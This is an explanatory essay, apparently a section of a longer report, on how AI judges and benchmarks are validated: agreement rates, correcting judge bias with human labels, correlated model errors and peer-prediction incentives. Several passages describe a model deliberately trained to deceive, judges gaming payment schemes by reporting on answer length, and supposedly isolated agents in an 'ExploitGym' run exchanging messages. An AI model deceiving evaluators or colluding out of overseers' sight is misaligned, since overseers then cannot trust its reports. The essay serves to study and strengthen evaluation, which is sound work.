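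People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Then they used thermometers to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and people trust it over their hands.

A harder problem was whether the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms. Testing this directly would require knowing the true temperature at each point, which would require a thermometer already known to be accurate. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers filled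 to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them.

This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, because they could all have shared an error. They did share a small one, which physicists later corrected using a theoretical definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance.

An answer key can improve in a similar way. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and a strong model answers 970 correctly. The model and the key will disagree on about 49 questions, roughly 19 because the key is wrong and 30 because the model is. Experts who review only those 49 can correct nearly all the mistakes in the key, even though the key was the standard for judging the model. They will miss any mistake the model and the key share.

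The comparison with thermometers is limited because developers change their models to suit a benchmark, while mercury expands the same way whether or not people use it to measure temperature.

### When the test shapes what it measures

The simplest case involves a single AI judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how a judge's verdicts can leak into the system it will later grade. A company might train a search engine on an AI judge's ratings, then report how highly the same judge rates its results. The leak can happen by accident, since a developer may pick up a judge's preferences through training data or common rules of thumb. The paper recommends comparing the judge's ranking of systems with one produced by people, especially for systems that may have learned from the judge.

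*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) makes a broader charge of circularity against AI research as a whole. Kalaitzidis thinks the goal itself moves, whereas Goodhart's law, as the paper understands it, assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. Researchers define an ability by what a benchmark can detect, build systems that do well on it, take the scores as proof of the ability, and eventually stop noticing anything the benchmark leaves out.

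In this loop, the test changes both the systems and the researchers' idea of what they are testing, whereas in the regress argument's loop, two evaluators vouch for each other. If Kalaitzidis is right, this is a serious problem for mutual support, since a dozen benchmarks could agree only because they rest on the same narrow idea of reasoning.

The paper's main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn by themselves from experience. They suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, and how many hours of language it must hear to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on such tests without the kind of learning they are supposed to detect. In one theory the proposal draws on, learning means correcting errors through constant feedback from the surroundings. To test for that, evaluators would have to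 interrupt the feedback and see whether the system stops adapting.

Kalaitzidis turns this into a general procedure. Evaluators state the ability they claim to measure, use theory to work out which features it requires, and ask whether a system without those features could still pass. The paper applies the procedure to a single proposal and reports no experiments. Some users don't need the procedure. A hospital, for example, may care only that a model's diagnoses are right, however it reaches them. The procedure matters more when people want to know how a model will behave in untested conditions.

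If researchers can't see the limits of their own ideas from within, as the strongest version of the charge holds, we need to explain how Kalaitzidis saw them. He drew on older theories of learning from outside mainstream AI. This is another case of independence, but between ideas rather than instruments.

He also says people should reject the procedure if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as tests built his way. The stable ranking in the ImageNot experiment gives some reason to doubt that benchmarks create their own success. But ImageNot set the same kind of labelling task as ImageNet, so the result couldn't show whether researchers had come to mistake labelling pictures for seeing.

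## How well can AI judges be checked against human labels?

Human labels show fairly well how an AI judge errs on the kinds of answers that people have labeled, but they are expensive and can be wrong. Using a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate a model, but by at most half when that model is at least as good as the judge.

### What 80 per cent agreement means

Evaluators check a judge by having people and the judge mark the same answers, then counting how often the verdicts match. The best-known test is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which language models picked the better of two chatbot answers or marked a single answer. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

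That figure is out of date, because it comes from an old model marking the answers of even weaker ones. It is also hard to interpret. Suppose that each person independently picks the more popular of two answers with the same probability. If two people agree 80 per cent of the time, that probability is about 89 per cent. A perfect judge, which always picked the more popular answer, would then agree with any one person only about 89 per cent of the time, nine points more than an ordinary rater would.

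Agreement can also be high by chance. If experts pass 95 per cent of a model's answers, a judge that passes a random 95 per cent will agree with the experts 90.5 per cent of the time.

A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily provide more information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its scores fell into only three distinguishable groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

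A judge may also do well in a check because the models it compares differ widely in ability. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested judges on models closer in ability, like the two versions of a model a developer might choose between. Every judge's correlation with human judgements was worryingly low when the models performed similarly. Some of this is expected, because in the earlier arithmetic a correlation of 0.89 fell to 0.53 among the top 1 per cent of models.

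Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers validate AI judges by their correlation with human scores without asking whether those scores are valid. One of their examples is SummEval, a dataset in which people rated summaries for fluency and other qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters had a written definition of fluency and looked at five summaries together.

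Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that tested AI judges on this dataset. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another wrote its own. The third used the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. Given these differences, it isn't clear what a judge's scores and the human scores have in common, even if they correlate.

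### Self-preference and style

Random mistakes by a judge mostly average out over many answers, but a consistent bias doesn't. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) lists several biases that earlier studies found. Models rate their own answers more favourably than those of other models. They prefer long answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality, and the order of the options affects their choice.

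Position bias is easy to deal with. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) randomises the order of the two answers separately for each question, so that neither model benefits from its position.

Self-preference is harder to correct because a model's own answers may be better. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's in 55 per cent of pairs, but A prefers its own in 65 per cent when it acts as the judge. The extra ten points look like bias, but no one could detect them from A's verdicts alone.

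There is some evidence that newer judges still have such biases. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts assess AI answers to executives' decision problems, also tried a frontier model as the judge. The study reproduced the biases reported in earlier research at the first attempt, but it tested only one judge.

Mistaking style for success is especially harmful when the judge grades an agent. An agent might identify a customer, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking even though the booking system returned an error. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such mistakes with a program that repeatedly revised a small judge's instructions, using runs whose true outcome was known. On customer-service tasks, the false-pass rate (how often the judge passes a failed run) was 11.5 per cent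 with the new instructions and 17.3 per cent with generic ones.

The two versions of the judge differed on only three runs. Quinn and colleagues accept that the gain in overall agreement isn't statistically significant. The drop in false passes comes from the same three runs, so it is just as uncertain. But they have a good argument for reporting false passes separately. Passing a failed agent can put a broken product in front of customers, while failing a good one usually requires only another run.

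The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer judges that do more than read, using explicit checks to reach a verdict. This should help with the failed booking if one of the checks is to look the booking up.

### What the judge isn't shown

A judge can't detect some errors from the answer alone. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that the first one gave a price range.

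Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. On a dataset of claims that should be supported by a source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by 19 points.

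In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

Extra material can also make judges less precise. When judges of news summaries saw a correct reference summary next to the article, they lost 82 per cent of the precision they had gained from the article. A news story can have many good summaries, so the judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

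The effects are worse if a system acts on the judge's reports. In an instruction-following test, an AI system initially met 84 per cent of the constraints on its answers. After it revised the answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, it met only 70 per cent. Telling it to revise, with no feedback, raised the figure to 87 per cent. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints was nearly as harmful. That case is closer to real use, where a company's rules are often in hidden instructions.

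Kumar and colleagues derived detailed predictions from a theory of control systems, but most of the quantitative ones failed, so the measurements are more informative than the theory.

A comparison with human labels can miss this problem. If the people labeling the reply about the second floor don't see the passages either, they will probably pass it too, and their agreement with the judge will make it look reliable.

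Adding more judges doesn't supply the missing passages, and it may help little even when nothing is missing. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models judged how pairs or groups of sentences relate. Their mistakes overlapped so much that, by one measure, the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

### How a few labels correct many verdicts

Even an accurate judge can rank good models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and evaluators use its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, while Model B gets those 80 right plus 15 more. B is more accurate, but it matches the key on only 85 questions, while A matches on 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes.

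Dorner and colleagues prove that if questions have only two possible answers, such a judge always reverses the ranking of models that correctly answer every question the judge answers correctly. They also used answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79 per cent accurate on MMLU, as the answer key for ten leading models, and the ranking changed a great deal.

A judge that agrees with the truth 80 per cent of the time on each model can rate one model 20 points too high and another 20 points too low. It is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 40 points apart. To guarantee the right order for models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99 per cent of the time on each.

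Evaluators can do much better by measuring the judge's average error and correcting for it. They have the judge mark a large number of the tested model's answers, N, and have experts mark a small random sample of n answers that the judge marks as well. The estimate of the model's true score is then

average judge score on the N answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on the n answers.

Suppose an AI judge passes 85 per cent of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, it passes 83 per cent and experts pass 78 per cent. Subtracting this average error of 5 points from the judge's 85 per cent gives a corrected score of 80 per cent. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's leniency on average without anyone having to identify its cause.

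A judge whose verdicts have little to do with the truth would only add noise. A refined version of the method therefore gives the judge's part a weight, estimated from the labelled answers, that shrinks to zero if the judge is useless. With the best weight and a very large N, the n labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The table applies this to 200 labels for a model that is right 80 per cent of the time.

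| Correlation of judge and truth | Equivalent number of labels | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | 2.4 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 2,051 | 0.9 points |

For pass-or-fail scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better unless it uses some information about the individual questions.

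High agreement doesn't ensure a high correlation. The judge that passed a random 95 per cent of answers had an agreement rate of 90.5 per cent and no average error, yet its correlation with the truth was zero. Its verdicts wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed. The evaluators can't skip the correction for such a judge, because they have to measure its average error to know that it is zero. They also have to measure it again for every model, since a judge can have no average error on one model and be too lenient on another.

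### Why the labels at most double in value

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels, however many answers it marks.

This is less surprising if we compare the judge with someone who passes every answer unread. When a model gets 80 per cent of its answers right, that person is also right 80 per cent of the time. A judge covered by the theorem makes at least as many mistakes. Out of 200 answers, 40 are wrong, so the judge makes at least 40 mistakes. At its most useful, it rejects all 40 wrong answers but also 40 good ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and its verdicts don't show which ones.

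With 200 labels and no judge, the standard error is 2.8 points. Under the theorem, a judge can help at most as much as doubling the labels, which would lower the standard error to 2.0 points. In this example, however, the maximum gain is twice the model's accuracy, so the judge is worth only 1.6 times as many labels at best, for a standard error of 2.2 points. The limit gets close to 2 only if the model is almost never wrong. Reaching a standard error of 1 point would take 1,600 labels without the judge and at least 1,000 with it.

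In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the best possible gain from pass-or-fail verdicts was below a factor of two in almost every case, and often well below it on MMLU. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass-or-fail verdict helped a little, but the gain was still below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues add that the gain rarely exceeded 50 per cent in earlier studies.

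The theorem also applies to human judges. If a company uses crowdworkers to mark answers and a few experts to correct them, and the crowdworkers are right no more often than the model being tested, the crowdworkers' marks can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

### Ways around the limit

The simplest way around the limit is to use a judge that is better at judging than the tested model is at its own task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. Such a judge is realistic when the tested model is small and cheap, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) relies on the second case in mathematics. It has models compare chains of reasoning and uses their choices to estimate a model's accuracy more precisely.

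Evaluators can also choose which answers the experts mark. The theorem assumes a uniform random sample, but labels are more informative where the judge's verdict is in doubt. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose items to label one at a time, favouring those a prediction model is unsure about, and update the predictions as labels arrive. They give items with a higher chance of selection less weight in the correction, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

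On eight datasets, the method usually needed fewer labels than an earlier one that went through the items in a fixed order and could not return to skipped ones. But it didn't always beat uniform sampling or ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the first predictions are poor, the method can choose the wrong items to label.

Choosing which cases to check helps most when failures are rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models more often on questions they were likely to get wrong, then corrected for the uneven sampling. This usually made each question more than twice as informative, and the gain was larger for models that seldom failed. The study didn't use AI judges, but the same approach should help in choosing which answers experts read.

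A third option is to accept a little bias in return for less noise. An older type of correction uses the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly rejects. Suppose the judge rejects 25 per cent of all answers, catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. The true share of bad answers is then (25 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 21 per cent. If the judge really catches only 70 per cent of the bad answers, the result is 25 per cent. With just 40 bad answers among the human labels, the estimated catch rate is typically off by about 6 points, which is enough to change the result noticeably.

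*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates all three quantities together and keeps the judge's two rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The estimate is biased if the ranges are wrong.

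These methods get more out of a limited supply of human labels, but they still need some. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human votes with a judge's predictions on a leaderboard that selects which models to show people as it runs. If the judge were perfect, the share of human votes could shrink towards zero. People have to keep voting when the judge is imperfect, although it can reduce how often they see weak models.

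The labels also go out of date. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that most of this work treats the judge's errors as fixed. If a judge's average score rises from 80 to 85 per cent over a month, the system may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. *Who Drifted* proposes a way to monitor which of the two has changed. Training a model against the judge can also make the judge's error much larger than it was when measured before training, so the developer needs new labels on the trained model's answers.

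### When the check on judges becomes a target

Researchers also publish benchmarks for judges and reward models, so developers don't have to collect their own labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* notes that RewardBench comes with results for 100 reward models and RewardBench 2 with results for 174. With so many entries, part of the winner's score is probably due to luck, as with the best of the fifty versions in the earlier example.

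A judge with a high score may also be a poor choice for training. In the creative writing experiments described earlier, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed set of stories, but training against them usually produced worse writing.

What a benchmark measures also depends on which verdicts it counts as correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that existing benchmarks mainly test whether a judge shares people's preferences. People may prefer a fluent proof to a clumsy one without noticing that the fluent one is wrong. A judge would then score higher for making the same mistake than for spotting it.

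Sometimes a model produces some of the labels that are treated as human. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Every judge came from the same family of models. For most cases, the agreement figures therefore show how well a judge matches another model. The paper describes this as a real weakness, but someone who saw only the agreement figure would not know about it.

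Benchmark makers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* examined more than 40 prominent benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method could change the result considerably. There are no standard rules for these choices, so a benchmark maker could try several methods and report the one that gives the highest agreement.

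Models can also write the tests. In Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, models wrote benchmarks for one another, and GPT 5.2 was the only winner. The essay recommends training leading models on the resulting tests, which would make the tests targets from the start.

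## What can be learned about judges when no correct answers are known?

Judges' verdicts give some information about their accuracy even when nobody knows the correct answers. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so judges who disagree often cannot both be highly accurate. Agreement is harder to interpret, because judges can agree by making the same mistake, and language models often do.

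### What disagreement rules out

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) warns in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that using experts to grade other experts without an answer key leads to "infinite monitoring chains". The paper proposes limiting this problem with logic, which doesn't need its own evaluator.

Suppose two AI judges mark the same Q answers as pass or fail and differ on d of them. Where they differ, exactly one is right. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Together they therefore give at most d + 2(Q − d) correct verdicts, and their accuracies add up to at most

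2 − d/Q.

If two judges differ on 6 answers out of 10, their accuracies add up to at most 140 per cent, so they can't both be more than 70 per cent accurate. A company that requires 80 per cent accuracy from every judge then knows that at least one of them falls short. This check never gives a false alarm, whatever the subject, but it doesn't show which judge falls short.

The same limit applies to people. The human evaluators in the MT-Bench comparison agreed with one another about 80 per cent of the time, so a typical pair can't both have been more than 90 per cent accurate, assuming the questions had correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should always report such a limit.

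Full agreement, on the other hand, doesn't rule out any level of accuracy, since two judges that never differ could both be right every time or wrong every time. A developer could even keep the alarm from going off by using two copies of the same judge.

Corrada-Emmanuel also tries to calculate a limit on the judges' accuracy on each label separately, but the worked example is wrong. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing "a", "b" or "tie" for each. According to the paper, they can't both be more than 46 per cent accurate on all three labels. But the paper's table of verdicts is consistent with an answer key of 6 "a", 16 "b" and 3 "tie", which would make both graders more than 60 per cent accurate on every label. The example also appeared in an earlier paper, and there seems to be no corrected version. The error doesn't affect the simpler limit above.

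### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Evaluators can get estimates rather than just limits if they assume something about how judges make mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records, where several observers may describe a patient differently and nobody knows the true description. Their method can start by treating the majority's answer as provisionally true. It then estimates each observer's error rates against those answers, gives more weight to observers who seem reliable, works out the answers again, and repeats until the estimates settle.

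The basic idea is easier to see with three judges and pass-or-fail verdicts. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong together, they agree on a share

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

of the answers. Now assume that the judges err independently of one another and equally often on good and bad answers. Then e₁₂ is simply e₁ × e₂, and the formula becomes

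2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' accuracies. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies.

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74 per cent of answers, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. If a is a pair's rate of agreement, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1, where p is A's accuracy. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and A is 90 per cent accurate. The same steps, which require no correct answers, give 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

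Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement, so evaluators also have to assume that the judges do better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail when answers are designed to fool the judges.

The assumption of independent errors is much more doubtful. It fails if all three judges are lenient, because their mistakes then fall mostly on the bad answers and coincide more often. Dawid and Skene's method can handle this by estimating separate error rates for each true label, but it still assumes that the judges err independently among answers with the same label.

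Platanios and colleagues report accuracy estimates within a few percentage points of the true values in two real applications. In one, a system sorted noun phrases into categories such as cities and fruit. One classifier used spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city), and another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Because these classifiers use such different evidence, they should be much less likely to make the same mistakes than two language models trained on many of the same web pages.

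### How shared mistakes flatter the judges

Suppose three judges are each 80 per cent accurate. A shared blind spot makes all of them get the same 10 per cent of answers wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. Each pair then agrees on about 82 per cent of answers, compared with 68 per cent if all their mistakes were independent. An evaluator who puts 82 per cent into the formula will conclude that the judges are 90 per cent accurate, which halves their real error rate. If the judges made all the same mistakes, they would agree on every answer, and the evaluator would estimate their accuracy at 100 per cent.

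Platanios and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't require independence. With three judges, there are seven unknown error rates (one for each judge, each pair and all three together) but only four agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. The method picks the one in which the errors are as independent as possible. In the blind-spot example it would still estimate the judges' accuracy at 90 per cent, because three independent judges with that accuracy would agree exactly as often as these do. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing something about the judges besides their verdicts.

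### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure shared mistakes on tests that do have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

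Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. This is evidence against the idea that better judges will also be more independent.

It can also be hard to tell whether two judges are really different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

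Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and the study attributes many of these shared errors to attractive wrong options. Whatever the cause, voting couldn't remove them. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, but identifying it requires an answer key.

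Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of judges. Nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges, it is

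k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges this gives 2.2 votes, close to the two votes the panel of 32 judges described earlier was worth. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that the figure for independent judges would have been about 0.02 per cent. Having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help much. It was right on 70.7 per cent of the items in the main dataset, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote, and was slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset.

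These sentences were harder to judge than most. A third of them came from those people disagreed on most, and a model that sided with a large minority still counted as wrong. But even on the easiest items, where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. By a rough estimate, ten people would have been worth four to six votes on the study's three language datasets. The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

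### Does it help to mix model families?

A common precaution is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, and measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the rate is

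p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each judge accepts 20 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each judge's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

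The two correlations are averages for pairs within a family and across families, which Gorbett and colleagues found using one type of probe to read the models' internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim at a rate of 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. An evaluator should therefore prioritise finding an accurate second judge over finding one from another company, although identifying an accurate judge again requires some labels.

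Probes made fewer shared errors than the models' written answers did (9.1 per cent against 13.3), but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so looking inside the models didn't provide an independent assessment.

### Asking the same question twice

Evaluators can detect some shared mistakes without labels by using questions whose answers are logically connected. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and evaluators can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

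Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and the evaluator cannot distinguish its answers from correct ones. The evaluator can therefore prove only that the shared error rate is at least 6 per cent, although it is actually 10 per cent.

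In the experiments, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone could show that at least 11 per cent were false. Checking for contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check works least well on judges trained to be consistent, because they seldom contradict themselves but can still be wrong. If developers start training judges to pass the check, it will find fewer errors whether or not the judges have improved.

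Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those both models accepted. This training also requires labels. Given one false claim and one true one, the detector rated the false one more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time on the kinds of data it had trained on, but only about 65 per cent on new kinds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Paying judges to be informative

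The methods so far take the judges' verdicts as given. Peer prediction tries to improve the verdicts by rewarding honesty. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed it for product reviewers. Each reviewer's payment depends on how well their report predicts another reviewer's report, so nobody needs to know whether the product is good.

Rewarding judges only for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure honest reports. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are good, and each of two judges independently assesses an answer correctly 80 per cent of the time. A judge that finds an answer bad should still expect the other to pass it 62 per cent of the time, because most answers are good. The judge therefore does best to report "pass", despite its own assessment.

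Peer prediction corrects for this by giving more credit for surprising agreement. One version pays a judge the logarithm of

(the chance of the other judge's report, given this judge's report) / (the chance of the other judge's report in general).

In the example, a judge reports "fail" 26 per cent of the time overall, but 38 per cent of the time when the other judge has also reported "fail". Each judge earns 0.39 if both report "fail", only 0.06 if both report "pass", which is common anyway, and loses 0.18 if they disagree. A judge that thinks an answer is bad can expect to gain 0.04 by saying so and to lose 0.04 by reporting "pass". Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, since no judge gains by lying if the others are honest.

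But it isn't the only equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes uninformative equilibria, in which the reports contain no information about the work, as a long-standing concern. The table shows each judge's average earnings in the example if all the judges follow the same strategy. In the middle column, the payment rule uses the chances that apply to honest judges. In the last column, the evaluator recalculates those chances from the judges' actual reports.

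| What every judge does | Payment with fixed chances | Payment with recalculated chances |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Always reports "pass" | 0.06 | 0 |
| Always reports "fail" | 0.39 | 0 |
| Fails the longer half of the answers | 0.22 | 0.69 |

With fixed chances, the judges earn thirty times as much by giving everything a failing grade as by being honest. Recalculating the chances solves this, because a report that never changes can't help predict anything. The mechanism in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* also uses reports on many tasks, and it guarantees a higher reward for honesty than for any strategy that avoids the work.

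The last row shows a problem that recalculating makes worse. Length is easy to see, so judges that all report on length predict one another perfectly. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that judges who skip the work have nothing in common to report. AI judges already tend to favour long answers, so this might happen without any deliberate cheating.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) concludes that, because of such low-effort signals, an evaluator who can check some reports against the truth does better to pay judges only for the checked reports. Adding peer prediction increases the number of spot checks needed to make honesty the most attractive outcome. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that this result assumes honest work takes no effort, but still considers it a potentially very strong criticism, because low-effort signals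 exist in many real settings. It describes later mechanisms that try to resist them, for example by paying careful judges to predict the low-effort signals that careless judges report.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's. An answer scores well if it makes the others easier to predict. The expert can be weak because it only has to predict answers, not decide which one is right.

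In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked less well when an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters chose the preferred answers. In another experiment, ordinary judges did worse than chance at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

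These results are impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, but the conditions were favorable. In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive, so its answers stood out. The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption by using a large and varied group of models, but the measurements of shared errors suggest that such a group may be hard to find.

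Even when the proof applies, it shows only that a model does best by reporting what it believes. If every model has learned the same false claim, they will all report it honestly and score well. The main theorems also cover only a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future work. Evaluators can't rule out collusion just by running the models separately, since the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym run were supposed to be isolated but still exchanged messages.

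## Who checks evaluators that have interests of their own?

Other evaluators can check them, as long as each one has more to lose by lying than by telling the truth. The chain of checks then doesn't have to end with an incorruptible evaluator. This fails if the evaluators collude, and it is hard to arrange when the company being evaluated chooses its evaluators and decides what they can see, as AI developers usually do.

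### Guards who watch one another

The Roman poet Juvenal thought it pointless to set guards over a wife, because nobody could trust the guards. In the Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) treats this as a serious problem for anyone who designs economic or political institutions. Each guard seems to need another guard, and the number of guards is limited.

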